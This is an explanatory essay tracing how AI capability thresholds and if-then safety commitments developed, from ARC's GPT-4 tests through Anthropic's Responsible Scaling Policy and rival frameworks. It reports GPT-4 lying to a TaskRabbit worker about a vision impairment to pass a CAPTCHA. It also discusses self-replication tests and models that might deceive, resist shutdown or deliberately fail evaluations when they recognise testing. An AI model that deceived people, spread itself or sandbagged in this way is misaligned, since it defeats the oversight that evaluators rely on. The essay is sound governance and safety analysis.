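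ARC gave GPT-4 scaffolding like that in Barnes's talk and tested whether the program, with a small amount of money and access to a language model, could make more money, set up copies of itself and protect itself. In the best-known episode, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker provided the solution. This was one step in a much longer process, and ARC found GPT-4 ineffective overall.

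But ARC had not really applied Barnes's threshold. It could not fine-tune GPT-4, and it did not have the final version, which could handle more text and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that ARC would need to test the final version, with fine-tuning, to judge the released model reliably. OpenAI released it anyway. It had not stated publicly which test result would have stopped the release, so this was a dangerous capability evaluation without an if-then commitment. METR later described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as "informal pilots" in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, and said that it should not be regarded as having audited either model.

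Later that year, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller account in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They tested agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on 12 tasks chosen to be easier than surviving and spreading in the real world. The agents completed only the easiest ones. In *ARC Evals new report*, a summary of the results, the team judged it highly unlikely that casual users without access to fine-tuning could bring these models close to the threshold. Kinniment and colleagues were much less confident about the next generation, and recommended further tests during its training.

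### Threats that specialists already understood

The GPT-4 tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks began differently, with experts whose fields already had threat models. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually consulted more than 50, including specialists in biological risk, chemistry, nuclear risk and cybersecurity. Weapons proliferation specialists know that an attacker needs information, materials and equipment, and cybersecurity specialists routinely distinguish finding a flaw in software from exploiting it. These experts could therefore ask which part of an attack GPT-4 made easier.

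In the weapons tests, the experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without a loss of accuracy. But its answers were often vague or impractical, longer ones were more likely to contain errors, and the experts could not get it to design new biochemical substances. In cybersecurity, GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. It was good at drafting phishing messages when given background on the victim.

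In one chemistry test, an expert connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the literature, modifying molecules and checking suppliers, used it to find purchasable alternatives to a harmless leukaemia drug, and then tried to buy one. The supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, yet the compound arrived at the expert's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had recognised the expert as a researcher or had made a mistake. A test of the model alone would have missed the address requirement and its possible failure, either of which could affect how dangerous the model's advice was.

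AI safety researchers contributed less on misuse than on models that spread by themselves. Specialists could supply most of the steps for misuse from their own fields, but nobody had experience of a self-spreading model. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues put both kinds of threat into a single table of nine dangerous capabilities.

### What can a threshold rule out?

A capability can be necessary for a harm without being sufficient. In discussing weapons, OpenAI called access to GPT-4 "an insufficient condition for proliferation", since an attacker would still need materials and equipment. Similarly, a model that can copy itself may have no tendency to do so, or may do so where people can easily shut it down. If a developer pauses whenever a model crosses a capability threshold, some of those pauses will not prevent any harm.

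Defenders of thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to identify when a model is too weak to be dangerous. If a threat requires an ability that the model lacks, the developer can dismiss that threat without knowing anything about the model's goals. Barnes reasoned this way in 2023. She considered alignment, or whether a model has the right goals, largely irrelevant to whether the models of the time were an existential risk, because they were not capable enough to be one whatever their goals. A model that crosses the threshold is not necessarily dangerous, but the developer then needs a different argument that it is safe.

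The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on the list of threats being complete. Let *C*₁ to *C*ₙ be the capabilities that *n* known routes to catastrophe require. The probability that a model causes a catastrophe is then at most

P(*C*₁) + … + P(*C*ₙ) + P(catastrophe by some other route).

Evaluations can reduce the first *n* terms. They cannot reduce the last, because it covers the routes that nobody has thought to test.

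Self-replication does not cover every route to catastrophe. Barnes's slides list two that it misses, persuasion on a very large scale and the misuse of narrow scientific abilities. Ngo and colleagues describe another, in which companies and governments gradually hand over control to AI because it is efficient. The AI would not need to steal servers, because its owners would keep buying more. Asking more experts helps to fill such gaps, but OpenAI admitted that its way of choosing them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about.

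The risk from known routes may also be higher than the tests suggest, because a low score can reflect weak testing. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in one benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A developer relying on the original score would have badly underestimated the model's capability.

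Testers can allow for some of this. They can fine-tune the model, as Barnes proposed, or correct its mistakes by hand to see whether it then finishes the task or immediately gets stuck again. They can also use tasks easier than the real threat, as Kinniment and colleagues did, so that a failure leaves some margin of safety. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle rule out misuse if the testers are better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. They are more pessimistic about a system acting on its own, which might deliberately fail a test or use abilities its testers never found. They also don't think developers can count on a simpler warning ability appearing before the dangerous one.

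Evaluators could therefore rule out danger most convincingly for models like text-davinci-003, which could not tell an empty search result from a successful one. This became harder as models improved. GPT-4o completed some of the steps in OpenAI's replication tasks but succeeded in none of 100 trials, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). By 2025, whether AI systems could replicate autonomously depended on how replication was defined. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) estimated that autonomous replication would require the ability to complete tasks that take a person weeks. It placed GPT-5 well below that threshold because the model had only an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours. But *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported that AI systems had already copied themselves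 to other machines and run there, which is only part of what Barnes's threshold required.

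## What did the 2023 proposals for extreme-risk evaluation add?

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities without stating which results would stop its release. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 24 May 2023) described how such tests could guide a developer's decisions, from planning a training run to monitoring a released model. The paper, whose authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, called for worrying results to delay training or release, but did not specify how bad a result had to be. Other proposals from 2023 went further in setting out what should trigger a response, what the response should be, or how to enforce it.

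### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Shevlane and colleagues divide the tests into two kinds. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations test whether it has a tendency to. A model might be able to write convincing lies but reliably decline to, while another might try to deceive people and be bad at it. Alignment evaluations look for behaviour such as resisting shutdown or pursuing long-term goals that nobody gave the model. Shevlane and colleagues expected these to be harder to build. A model that says in conversation that it doesn't mind being switched off may behave differently when it has a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

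They list nine dangerous capabilities, and acknowledge that the list is incomplete:

- Cyber-offence: finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems without being caught.
- Deception: telling believable lies and keeping track of what to conceal.
- Persuasion and manipulation: changing people's beliefs, or getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't.
- Political strategy: planning how to gain and use political influence.
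- Weapons acquisition: getting hold of weapons or helping to build them.
- Long-horizon planning: making plans with many steps and adapting them to obstacles.
- AI development: building new AI systems, or making existing ones more dangerous.
- Situational awareness: knowing that it is a model, and whether people are training, testing or using it.
- Self-proliferation: escaping its environment, earning money and running further AI systems.

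Some capabilities are dangerous mainly in combination, and a person could supply whichever skills the model lacks. One test in progress at Google DeepMind was a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word.

Shevlane and colleagues use "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society and politics. Their examples of disruption range from war between states to a significant decline in the quality of public debate, which is much harder to measure. These figures describe harm that might occur, so they are not capability thresholds. A tester would still need to know which score on "Make-me-say" made such harm likely.

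"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it has the wrong goals. Developers can therefore apply the rule without knowing the motives of the users or the model. To release a highly dangerous model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended. This resembles an if-then commitment, but it leaves developers to judge which capabilities are "sufficient" and which controls and evidence are "very strong".

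### From test results to decisions

In the proposed workflow, developers test earlier models and small experimental versions before training begins, use the results to predict what the planned model will be able to do, and then repeat the tests at intervals during training. If the results are worrying enough, they delay or pause the run, find out why the problem arose, and change the training method or accept a weaker model. Shevlane and colleagues advise companies to prepare for this by having other work ready for the idle computers and by not promising investors or customers specific release dates for particular models.

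The evaluation results help the developer decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. The developer then expands access gradually and continues testing, because users may find abilities that the testers missed. It also reports worrying results to other developers or regulators, and shares its risk assessment with outsiders who can criticise it. Security measures include isolating the model, monitoring its behaviour, requiring two people to approve changes and being able to cut off its access quickly.

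The paper does not pair any fixed threshold with a fixed safeguard. It mentions thresholds in only two places. It recommends that tests cover a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can see a model approaching "possible danger thresholds", and it suggests that developers tell each other when a model passes certain thresholds, which they could set high to avoid revealing commercial secrets. An appendix lists things a developer could restrict, such as the number of users or the model's access to tools, but does not link any restriction to a test result.

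Suppose two companies find that their models can guide a novice through half the steps of making a weapon. One cancels its release, and the other adds a filter and goes ahead. Both could claim to have followed the workflow. Shevlane told Fortune, in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023), that safety standards would need tools for working out what a system can do. Measuring before setting rules is reasonable, though a company could also stay at the measuring stage indefinitely.

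### Clymer's triggers and obligations

Joshua Clymer's *Safety standards* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, has the structure that Shevlane and colleagues left out. Clymer defines a safety standard as a policy with a triggering condition, which tracks how dangerous a system is, and obligations that apply once the system meets that condition. A company could adopt the policy voluntarily, or a law could impose it. In his main example, the trigger is a system's ability to replicate autonomously. Before deploying such a system, its developer must spend at least 5% of the training cost on security audits over one month.

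Clymer also defines a "capability" as anything that someone with unrestricted access could get a system to do for less than a stated budget. Shevlane and colleagues do not define the term, as Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. Under Clymer's definition, a filter that blocks dangerous answers doesn't take a model below the threshold, since a thief could remove the filter cheaply. Without a rule like this, a developer could count the same filter twice, first as a reason the model is not dangerous and then as the safeguard for a dangerous model.

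A trigger can also be based on indirect evidence, such as the amount of training computation or the abilities of an earlier model. For instance, if people have used GPT-4 to find flaws in software, a regulator could presume that GPT-5 can do it too. Clymer also proposes fining a company that skipped the required checks and deployed a system that later turned out to have the capability. The fine would give companies a reason to search thoroughly for dangerous abilities, or to take the precautions without waiting for proof.

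A company could meet the 5% rule by spending the money and still have poor security. Another of Clymer's obligations depends on test results. The company may not proceed until outside testers have spent an agreed sum over an agreed period without finding a specified hazard. If they find one, the company must try to fix it, and testing starts again.

Most of the amounts in the post are blank, and Clymer drew up the list of obligations in a few hours. One possible trigger is a system that can persuade people to hand over more than $*x* in half an hour. Nobody knows what value of *x* would be dangerous, a problem Barnes had already identified with a similar test. Clymer also wrote that he didn't know which of his ideas were new, because most of the discussion had not been public. The post shows that people were discussing triggers paired with obligations in 2023, but it is poor evidence that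 he invented them.

### What experts agreed to

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, measured how much support such practices had. They invited 92 experts to take a survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023, and received 51 replies, about half of them from people at AI companies. Fifty respondents agreed that companies developing AGI should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the other one didn't know. Forty-seven, or 92%, agreed that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". (Some later papers give 93%, probably because someone added two rounded percentages.)

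The survey closed before Shevlane and colleagues published their paper, so the paper did not create this agreement. But the agreement is not independent support for the paper, since at least seven respondents co-wrote it. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably favoured experts they already knew, and suggest that later surveys include people from fields such as safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power.

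The 92% figure is also little help in deciding where to set a threshold. One expert might want to pause when a model can help a novice follow a known recipe, and another only when it can design a new pathogen, yet both could agree with the statement. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of their statements had raised agreement throughout the survey. Company staff supported pausing somewhat less strongly than other respondents, averaging 1.4 compared with 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2, though the difference could be due to chance.

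None of the survey's 50 statements was about whether companies should set their thresholds in advance. Asked to suggest missing practices, one respondent proposed that companies define "red lines" for their work ahead of time. Two others wanted companies to adopt clauses like the one in OpenAI's charter, under which a company would merge with or assist a rival.

### Four levels of risk

In July 2023 a group from universities, think tanks and AI companies proposed a set of rules that governments could enforce. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which they revised that November, match four levels of assessed risk to different rules for release:

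| Assessed risk | Example of a model | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer simple biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Limit who can get the weights, and monitor it for perhaps 12 months |
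| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | An assistant that can help develop vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Release it only with strong safeguards, such as identity checks and banned uses |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably control | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture | Do not release it; protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

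This goes further than Shevlane and colleagues' workflow because each level has its own response, and the last one includes a duty to hold back. The boundaries between levels are still matters of judgement, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Their example for the top level, a model that can design a new pathogen and have it made, is also extreme. A model could meaningfully help a novice with a known weapon, which is OpenAI's current threshold for its "High" level, long before it reached that point.

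They also adopt the baseline OpenAI had used to assess GPT-4. A capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk compared with what people could do without it.

Anderljung and colleagues doubted that voluntary rules would be enough, and discussed fines, inspections and requiring a licence to release or even develop the most dangerous models. A regulator would need to know which models to cover before anyone had tested them, so the revised version of their paper offered a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations as one option. They did not firmly recommend it, partly because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation.

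They listed many uncertainties, including whether advanced models would continue to need resources that only a few companies have. They worried that licences could entrench those companies or that governments could abuse their new powers. Some authors would have defined frontier AI by its novelty and breadth, which wouldn't require judging its danger first. Being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim, so the long author list is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

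### Pausing together

A developer that pauses alone may lose its position. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six, it ends up three months behind. If both pause, it keeps its lead. In September 2023, the month Anthropic published its policy, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
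2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers are told about the failure and pause similar work too.
4. The developer investigates the dangerous capability and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only once certain safety thresholds have been reached.

The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or the law. Alaga and Schuett thought a shared auditor offered the best balance between what was desirable and what was achievable, though they wanted legal requirements eventually. Competitors who agree among themselves to stop work may violate antitrust law, but they might avoid this if the auditor notified each of them separately.

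The third step might have met resistance. In the survey, only 16 of the 38 people who answered the question agreed that companies should notify one another before deploying a powerful model, the lowest figure for any statement. But that question was about ordinary releases, and a warning after a failed test may have more support.

Unlike Bostrom's tripwire, the scheme includes a way to restart. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the threshold for resuming work might be stricter than the one for stopping it, requiring a model to pass harder and more varied tests. But they set neither threshold, and they call the danger threshold one of the most important and difficult parts of the scheme. Leaving it vague would also make the scheme easier to abuse. They warn that a leading company might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, and that a lagging company might do so to catch up.

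### Can the warning come early enough?

All these proposals rely partly on testing a model after at least some of its training, by which time it may already be dangerous. Someone could steal it, or it could cause harm while the company uses it internally. Alaga and Schuett concede that pausing alone might not be enough if a model fails its tests. In 2024, Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that critics still feared people would recognise the danger too late.

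Shevlane and colleagues argue that weaker models can give early warning, so they want tests before and during training. Google DeepMind titled its announcement *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023). Early warning works best if testers measure partial progress, because all-or-nothing scoring can hide steady improvement. If a small model gets each step of a 20-step task right 80% of the time, a tester who runs 20 full attempts has a 79% chance of seeing no successes. Scores on the individual steps would show the model's progress. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its researchers had described ways to assess how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails.

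Shevlane and colleagues list several limits of their approach. The warning is less reliable if an ability appears only in larger models. A model may also have abilities that nobody has found. For example, GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step. A model that recognises a test may behave well on purpose. There may also be routes to disaster that nobody has thought of. The danger also depends on things outside the model, such as tools that other people release later. They add that there were too few outside evaluators, and that people might trust the results too much.

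They also note that acting on test results could make the tests less informative. Suppose a developer tries 100 training methods. Ten produce safe models, 88 produce models that visibly misbehave, and two produce models that misbehave only when nobody is testing them. If the developer discards every model that fails, 12 remain, and the share that are deceptive rises from one in 50 to one in six. Removing the 88 bad models is still a large benefit. Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some tests private so that developers cannot train models to pass them, but a model that can tell when it is being tested could pass a private test too.

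## Who first tied thresholds to promised safeguards?

While other researchers were publishing proposals in 2023, a small group based mostly in Berkeley was trying to get AI companies to adopt one. Anthropic was the first to do so, in September 2023. The group had already been working on the idea for at least a year, much of it in private, so it is easier to tell when a company first promised safeguards tied to thresholds than who first had the idea.

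### From a job advertisement to a standard

The earliest clear public statement of the idea may be in a job advertisement. On 9 September 2022, Barnes announced that ARC's new evaluations team, which later became METR, was hiring. The team wanted to produce measurements that AI companies could base commitments on. In its example, a company whose model reached a capability threshold would not train a larger one until it had also reached an alignment threshold. Both thresholds were placeholders, but the example included a trigger, a required safeguard and a commitment not to proceed without it. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, supervised the project, and Karnofsky advised it.

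Karnofsky was then running Open Philanthropy with a colleague and writing a blog about AI. That December, *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compared AI developers to racers crossing a minefield in which one mine could kill them all. Moving too fast might cause a disaster, but moving too slowly might let a less careful developer win. One of his remedies started with tests for dangerous systems. The leading companies would promise not to build or deploy any system that the tests showed to be dangerous, newer companies would feel pressure to do the same, and regulations and treaties would follow. He didn't yet describe any protections that would allow a company to continue, so this version was closer to Bostrom's tripwire than to the example in the job advertisement.

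In *What AI companies can do today to help*, posted on 20 February 2023, Karnofsky suggested that companies state in advance how they would decide that building more powerful models had become too dangerous. He thought these commitments should generally be non-binding, because nobody could predict the future well enough to write good binding ones. Three days later, in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, he announced that he would take leave, initially for about three months, to work on safety standards with ARC and others. He reported "significant interest from some AI labs" in regulating themselves this way.

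Karnofsky also had a conflict of interest, because his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and at the time owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A commenter on the announcement warned that companies could easily end up with rules designed mainly to look helpful and keep governments away, and that conflicts of interest could bias the people writing them. Karnofsky replied that he regularly disclosed the conflict at the start of meetings, and that he might limit himself to advice or decide he could not work on standards at all.

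By June the proposal had a recognisable if-then form. Karnofsky (2023), in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, imagined a voluntary standard for models that seem able to replicate autonomously, meaning that they could plausibly create thousands of copies of themselves with tens of millions of dollars at their disposal. A company with such a model could not deploy it, or significantly scale up its AI, without strong assurances about security and alignment. Reputable outsiders would test the company's security by trying to break in, and the company would publish its reasons for believing that the model was aligned and invite comments.

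Karnofsky called this standard "hacky and imperfect" and expected companies to find ways around it, such as choosing a lenient auditor. He still thought it would make releasing a risky model more troublesome and give companies a financial reason to invest in alignment. His larger hope was that governments would eventually copy the standard and hire the people who ran it, because he thought governments usually preferred to take over something that already worked.

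Karnofsky claimed no credit for the ideas in the playbook, which he said leaned heavily on conversations with Christiano and another researcher, Carl Shulman. In its later acknowledgements, METR credited Christiano with much of the "intellectual content and design" of responsible scaling policies, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter, a member of METR's staff, for help with framing and language. Acknowledgements between close colleagues don't prove who had an idea first, but these two are consistent, and Karnofsky's is against his own interest.

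### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It described the policy as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. It also mentioned emerging proposals from the UK, the EU and the US, but did not identify anything it had taken from them.

The policy covered catastrophes that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. Each level had two sets of protections. Containment measures addressed the risks of merely possessing a model, chiefly theft, so Anthropic had to have them in place before training. Deployment measures had to be in place before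 anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff.

| Level | What the model can do | Needed to train and store it | Needed to let anyone use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe; a chess program, for example | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 (Claude 2) | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but is too unreliable to be much use to an attacker | Security against opportunistic thieves, and tests for signs of ASL-3 | Rules for users, refusal training, and ways to report problems |
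| ASL-3 | Substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of replicating autonomously | Security that would probably stop terrorists and criminals, and make theft expensive for a state | Red-teaming by leading experts who fail to get seriously dangerous help, and automatic detection of misuse |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Either of the abilities listed for ASL-3 was enough to put a model at that level. For misuse, Anthropic compared the model with sources such as search engines and textbooks, but not with other companies' language models, since otherwise each company could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. For replication, the trigger was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that Anthropic had developed in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. An outsider could check that figure, but the misuse trigger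 was much vaguer because Anthropic was still developing its tests for biological weapons and acknowledged that people disagreed about the threat models.

A model also counted as ASL-3 if someone could bring it up to that level for less than 1% of its training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that meant a skilled team could do it with less than $1 million of further work. As under Clymer's definition of a capability, refusal training did not lower a model's level, because a thief could undo it for less than 1% of the training cost.

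Anthropic could deploy an ASL-3 model only if expert red-teamers failed to get information from it that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. The company expected the experts to spend at least dozens of hours on each subject. If customers could fine-tune the model, the red team had to be able to do so too. Anthropic acknowledged that a model whose weights were public might never pass.

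### When Anthropic had to test, and when it had to stop

Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It also promised to test them whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is the amount of computation that training would have required without improvements in method. A company that doubles its computation and makes its training twice as efficient has increased its effective compute fourfold.

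The tests were supposed to give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic aimed for a buffer of six times, so if a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of *D*, the tests should trigger at *D*/6. In the worst case, a model narrowly avoids triggering the tests and then grows fourfold before the next ones. It is then at

4 × *D*/6 ≈ 0.67*D*,

which is still below the danger level. With tests only at every eightfold increase, the same model could reach 1.33*D* before anyone checked.

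The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knew *D*. No dangerous model existed for comparison, so Anthropic had to guess which test scores corresponded to a sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute. Better ways of using an existing model could also exhaust the buffer between tests. Anthropic admitted that it wasn't possible to establish a firm upper limit on what a model could do.

If a test triggered and the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic could switch them on and continue training. Otherwise it had to pause and investigate, and what it did next depended on what it found:

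- If the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the next level, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before resuming.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and its leaders would consider deleting them.

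The rule for models already on sale was less strict. If Anthropic discovered that a released model could pass the tests after all, it would stop supplying new customers and look for serious risks to existing ones. It expected that it would rarely need to withdraw the model.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and made one staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Its board had to approve any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe. It would first have to consult governments and make its case in public.

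This policy has all five components of an if-then commitment, but only as far as ASL-3. For more capable models, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, ASL-5 before training an ASL-4 model, and so on. It compared this to "building the airplane while flying it". Anthropic would therefore always have a next threshold, but it had not committed to any particular protections against the most dangerous systems.

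### METR's explanation and Karnofsky's memory

A week after Anthropic's announcement, ARC Evals (now METR) explained the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. It wanted such policies to combine thresholds, protections, early tests and a commitment to pause, as Anthropic's did. It also wanted some form of accountability, so that outsiders could check whether a company was following its policy and the company couldn't quietly rewrite it. For some capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, ARC Evals thought a policy might require an indefinite pause.

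METR also suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if other developers' work posed an unacceptable risk and the company had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. This admission was presumably required to discourage frivolous use of the clause.

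In 2026 Karnofsky, by then working at Anthropic, recalled three goals for the policies he had helped METR to "develop and pitch":

1. To make companies work urgently on protections, since a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard that it had itself linked to safety.
2. To try out practices that governments could later turn into regulation.
3. To build agreement and common knowledge about how dangerous AI systems were becoming and what would reduce the risk.

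He added that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He was a participant recalling events more than two years later, and he was defending changes to Anthropic's policy that he had led.

METR's 2023 explanation supports the first two goals fairly closely. METR argued that a policy would show a company which protections to work on first and would give the world practice for broader rules. METR gave common knowledge much less prominence, though it did hope the policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry.

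The documents from the time emphasize pausing more than Karnofsky remembers. The escape clause fits his memory, since it shows that METR did not want careful companies to stop in all circumstances while others raced ahead. But METR also expected the policies to halt development wherever tests found dangerous capabilities that companies couldn't handle. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, described the company's commitment to pause or delay as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy. Readers had good reason to think that pausing was central, and Karnofsky accepted in 2026 that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

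### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind differed

METR had hoped more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published a "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Karnofsky compared both frameworks with Anthropic's policy in his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

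OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, before and after adding safeguards. It would deploy a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. For example, OpenAI could release a model that rated high because it could give a novice a great deal of help with a weapon, if refusals and filters brought the rating down to medium. Anthropic's policy listed protections that an ASL-3 model had to have, while OpenAI's left the choice of protections open as long as they lowered the rating. This gave OpenAI more freedom to find a better safeguard, but made the decision depend heavily on whoever judged the rating after safeguards.

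Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It left safeguards to be chosen case by case and was less definite about stopping. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further work "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. More precise tests could be a sensible response to an ambiguous result, but they would also let the company continue without the missing safeguards.

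### A general name

None of the three companies called its policy a set of "if-then commitments". Bengio and colleagues introduced the phrase in a paper published on 24 October 2023. Most of the paper's 24 authors were academics. They defined the commitments as "specific safety measures" that companies would take if they found "specific red-line capabilities" in their systems, and wanted the commitments to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny. The passage cites no existing policy, so we can't tell from it whether they were generalising from Anthropic's.

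*Science* published a revised version in May 2024 under the title *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. It keeps the phrase and adds that regulators should draw on the best commitments when setting standards for everyone. It also applies the same reasoning to governments, calling for policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", with requirements that tighten if AI advances rapidly and relax if it slows down. Because tests can miss dangerous capabilities, the paper calls for a large margin of safety in any decision based on a red line.

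Karnofsky used the phrase in his Carnegie Endowment primer and acknowledged that it came from an earlier paper, probably this one. He presented the commitments as something companies could adopt and regulators could enforce. He also thought they could help with the argument over models whose weights are public. People could try to agree on which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release that way, instead of debating whether releasing weights is good or bad.

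He expected companies and others to spend one or two years publishing and testing commitments, followed by formal industry standards and outside audits. He thought regulation might be possible after about two years. He considered the approach a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, because there may be no single capability to watch for. A second Carnegie paper that December sketched possible tripwires for a wider range of risks.

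### The dispute of October 2023

The first policies divided people who agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Siméon Campos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, argued that they ignored established risk management. Companies in other dangerous industries normally first decide how much risk is acceptable, then show that they stay below that level. Campos was right that Anthropic's policy described the size of the catastrophes it covered but set no limit on their probability. It is less clear that a limit would have improved the policy, because nobody could estimate the probabilities well enough to know whether a company was complying. But a company required to publish even a poor estimate would have had to admit how little it knew, which might have been useful to the public.

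Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that the policies would stop anyone, and Anthropic's policy gave some grounds for this doubt. After a worrying result, Anthropic, which would want to continue, would itself decide whether its test had been too cautious, and its board could change the policy. Either step would cause some embarrassment, because Anthropic had promised to record changes publicly before acting on them. But that was the main penalty, and a company might well accept it to avoid losing its market position.

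Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the policies as well-designed pauses. Campaigners were then calling for an immediate pause, and he thought a pause also needed a condition for ending it. Without one, it might end when people lost patience, whether or not anything had become safer. Anthropic's policy had such a condition for ASL-3, allowing training to resume once the required security was in place. His argument was weaker for ASL-4, since Anthropic hadn't decided what conditions would allow training to resume.

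Christiano's defence depended much more on what governments would do. He thought even very good policies would leave a large risk. An effective global pause would reduce it further, he thought, but would be costly and politically difficult. He supported the policies partly because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had significant reservations if he had expected them to make it less likely.

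Critics feared that governments would treat a company's promises as evidence that they didn't need to act, rather than as a minimum to build on. On 26 October, after complaints from readers, METR edited its explanation to make clear that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation. According to the note on the edit, readers had also worried that METR seemed to prefer conditional pauses to an immediate one, even if an immediate pause could be global and reliable. METR's staff did not all agree about pausing, and the note links to separate statements by Christiano and Barnes.

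## What was borrowed from biosafety and other risk fields?

By the time Anthropic published its policy in 2023, nuclear plants, banks and fisheries had worked for decades under rules that tied a measurement to a required response. The first if-then commitments look a lot like those rules, but resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing. The borrowing from biosafety is the best documented, because Anthropic acknowledged it.

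### Asilomar and the biosafety levels

A biosafety level is a set of precautions for a laboratory, and the US has four. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and requires little more than a sink and basic safe practices. At level 2, which covers germs such as salmonella, staff restrict access to the laboratory and use a ventilated cabinet for work that might create a spray. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious disease when someone inhales them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, so air has to flow into the laboratory, not out. At level 4, staff working with viruses such as Ebola wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the virus inside sealed cabinets.

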